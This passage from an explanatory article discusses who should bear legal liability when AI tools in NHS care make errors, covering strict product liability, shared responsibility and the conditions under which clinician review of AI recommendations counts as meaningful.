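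Medical Protection wants Britain to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability, so that a patient would have to prove a defect but not carelessness. It expects this to encourage safer design and make doctors more willing to use AI. A defect could still be hard to prove. If a developer discloses that 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong, one wrong recommendation does not prove that the system is defective.

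The organisation has a financial interest because it helps members with the cost of claims. It also part-funded the work by Lawton and colleagues. The public pays the compensation for most NHS care, so the reform would protect NHS budgets at least as much as individual doctors. According to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026), the government agreed to review the proposals, and NHS Resolution, which handles claims against English hospitals, is drafting guidelines on AI liability.

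Many others think the law is unclear. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare received 761 responses to its call for evidence. In each group of respondents, between 77% and 88% thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. The Taskforce, however, concludes that existing English law can resolve most disputes over AI.

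The Commission's final report recommends that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility. Contracts should set out which risks the supplier and the hospital each control, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight" of responsibility after the software goes live, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's recognition of the liability-sink risk but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation on product liability law, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. A contract can divide the cost of an error between a hospital and its supplier, but it does not usually give an injured patient a new claim against the supplier.

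### Why clinicians should keep some responsibility

There are good reasons not to move all liability to developers. A doctor at the bedside can notice problems nobody has recorded, and patients want somebody they can hold to account. Nazem (2026), writing for another doctors' defence organisation in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, shares its concern about unfair blame but accepts that doctors are still responsible for clinical decisions. He uses discharge summaries as an example because they often become the definitive record of a hospital stay.

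Liability also affects how carefully people work. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommended discharges, doctors miss 20 of the 50 unsafe ones. At £10,000 each, those 20 cause £200,000 of harm. If doctors stopped checking because the developer would pay for any mistake, all 50 would go ahead and the harm would rise to £500,000.

If doctors and hospitals bear the whole cost of errors, developers have less reason to prevent them. Suppose a developer could spend £50,000 to halve the number of errors, preventing £100,000 of harm. It would save none of that £100,000 itself. It might still spend the money to win customers if hospitals could compare error rates, but few suppliers publish them. It therefore makes sense for developers to answer for defects, hospitals for staffing and setup, and clinicians for errors they had a fair chance to catch.

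### What makes a review real

Whether a clinician had a fair chance depends on time, information, competence and authority to refuse. The laws above cover these unevenly.

| Condition | Where the law addresses it | Evidence that review is real | Sign that review is nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Mostly implied, for example by "meaningful human involvement" in British law | Logs show that reviewers spend long enough to read the relevant results | A doctor approves dozens of cases within minutes |
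| Information | Medicare Advantage rules and California's SB 1120 require attention to the individual patient | The reviewer opens the current record before signing | The reviewer sees only the software's summary |
| Competence | Article 26 of the AI Act and SB 1120 | The reviewer knows this kind of patient and catches planted errors | The hospital assigns whoever is free |
| Authority to refuse | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, and European guidance on Article 22 | Refusals take effect and staff face no penalty for them | Staff risk discipline for departing from the prediction |

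A reviewer's time is easier to measure than their qualifications or access to the record. Potter describes a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna in which patients allege that its doctors refused claims in batches, at about one a second. Nobody can read a patient's history in a second, so even a highly qualified doctor with full access to the record could not meaningfully review it at that speed.

Authority is harder to measure because a hospital can grant it in policy but discourage doctors from using it. A ward doctor may be free to refuse any discharge recommendation but have to explain each refusal to a bed manager while patients wait in the emergency department. Accepting a recommendation could then take one click while refusing it takes ten minutes, so the doctor might accept some recommendations despite doubts.

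None of these laws sets a minimum review time or detection rate, so after an injury a court would probably look at the facts of the case. The record system's logs could show which results the doctor opened, how long the review took and how many other cases were waiting. The logs would count against a doctor who had an hour to review five patients and never opened the potassium result, but they would count against the hospital if it had assigned 60 patients for that hour.
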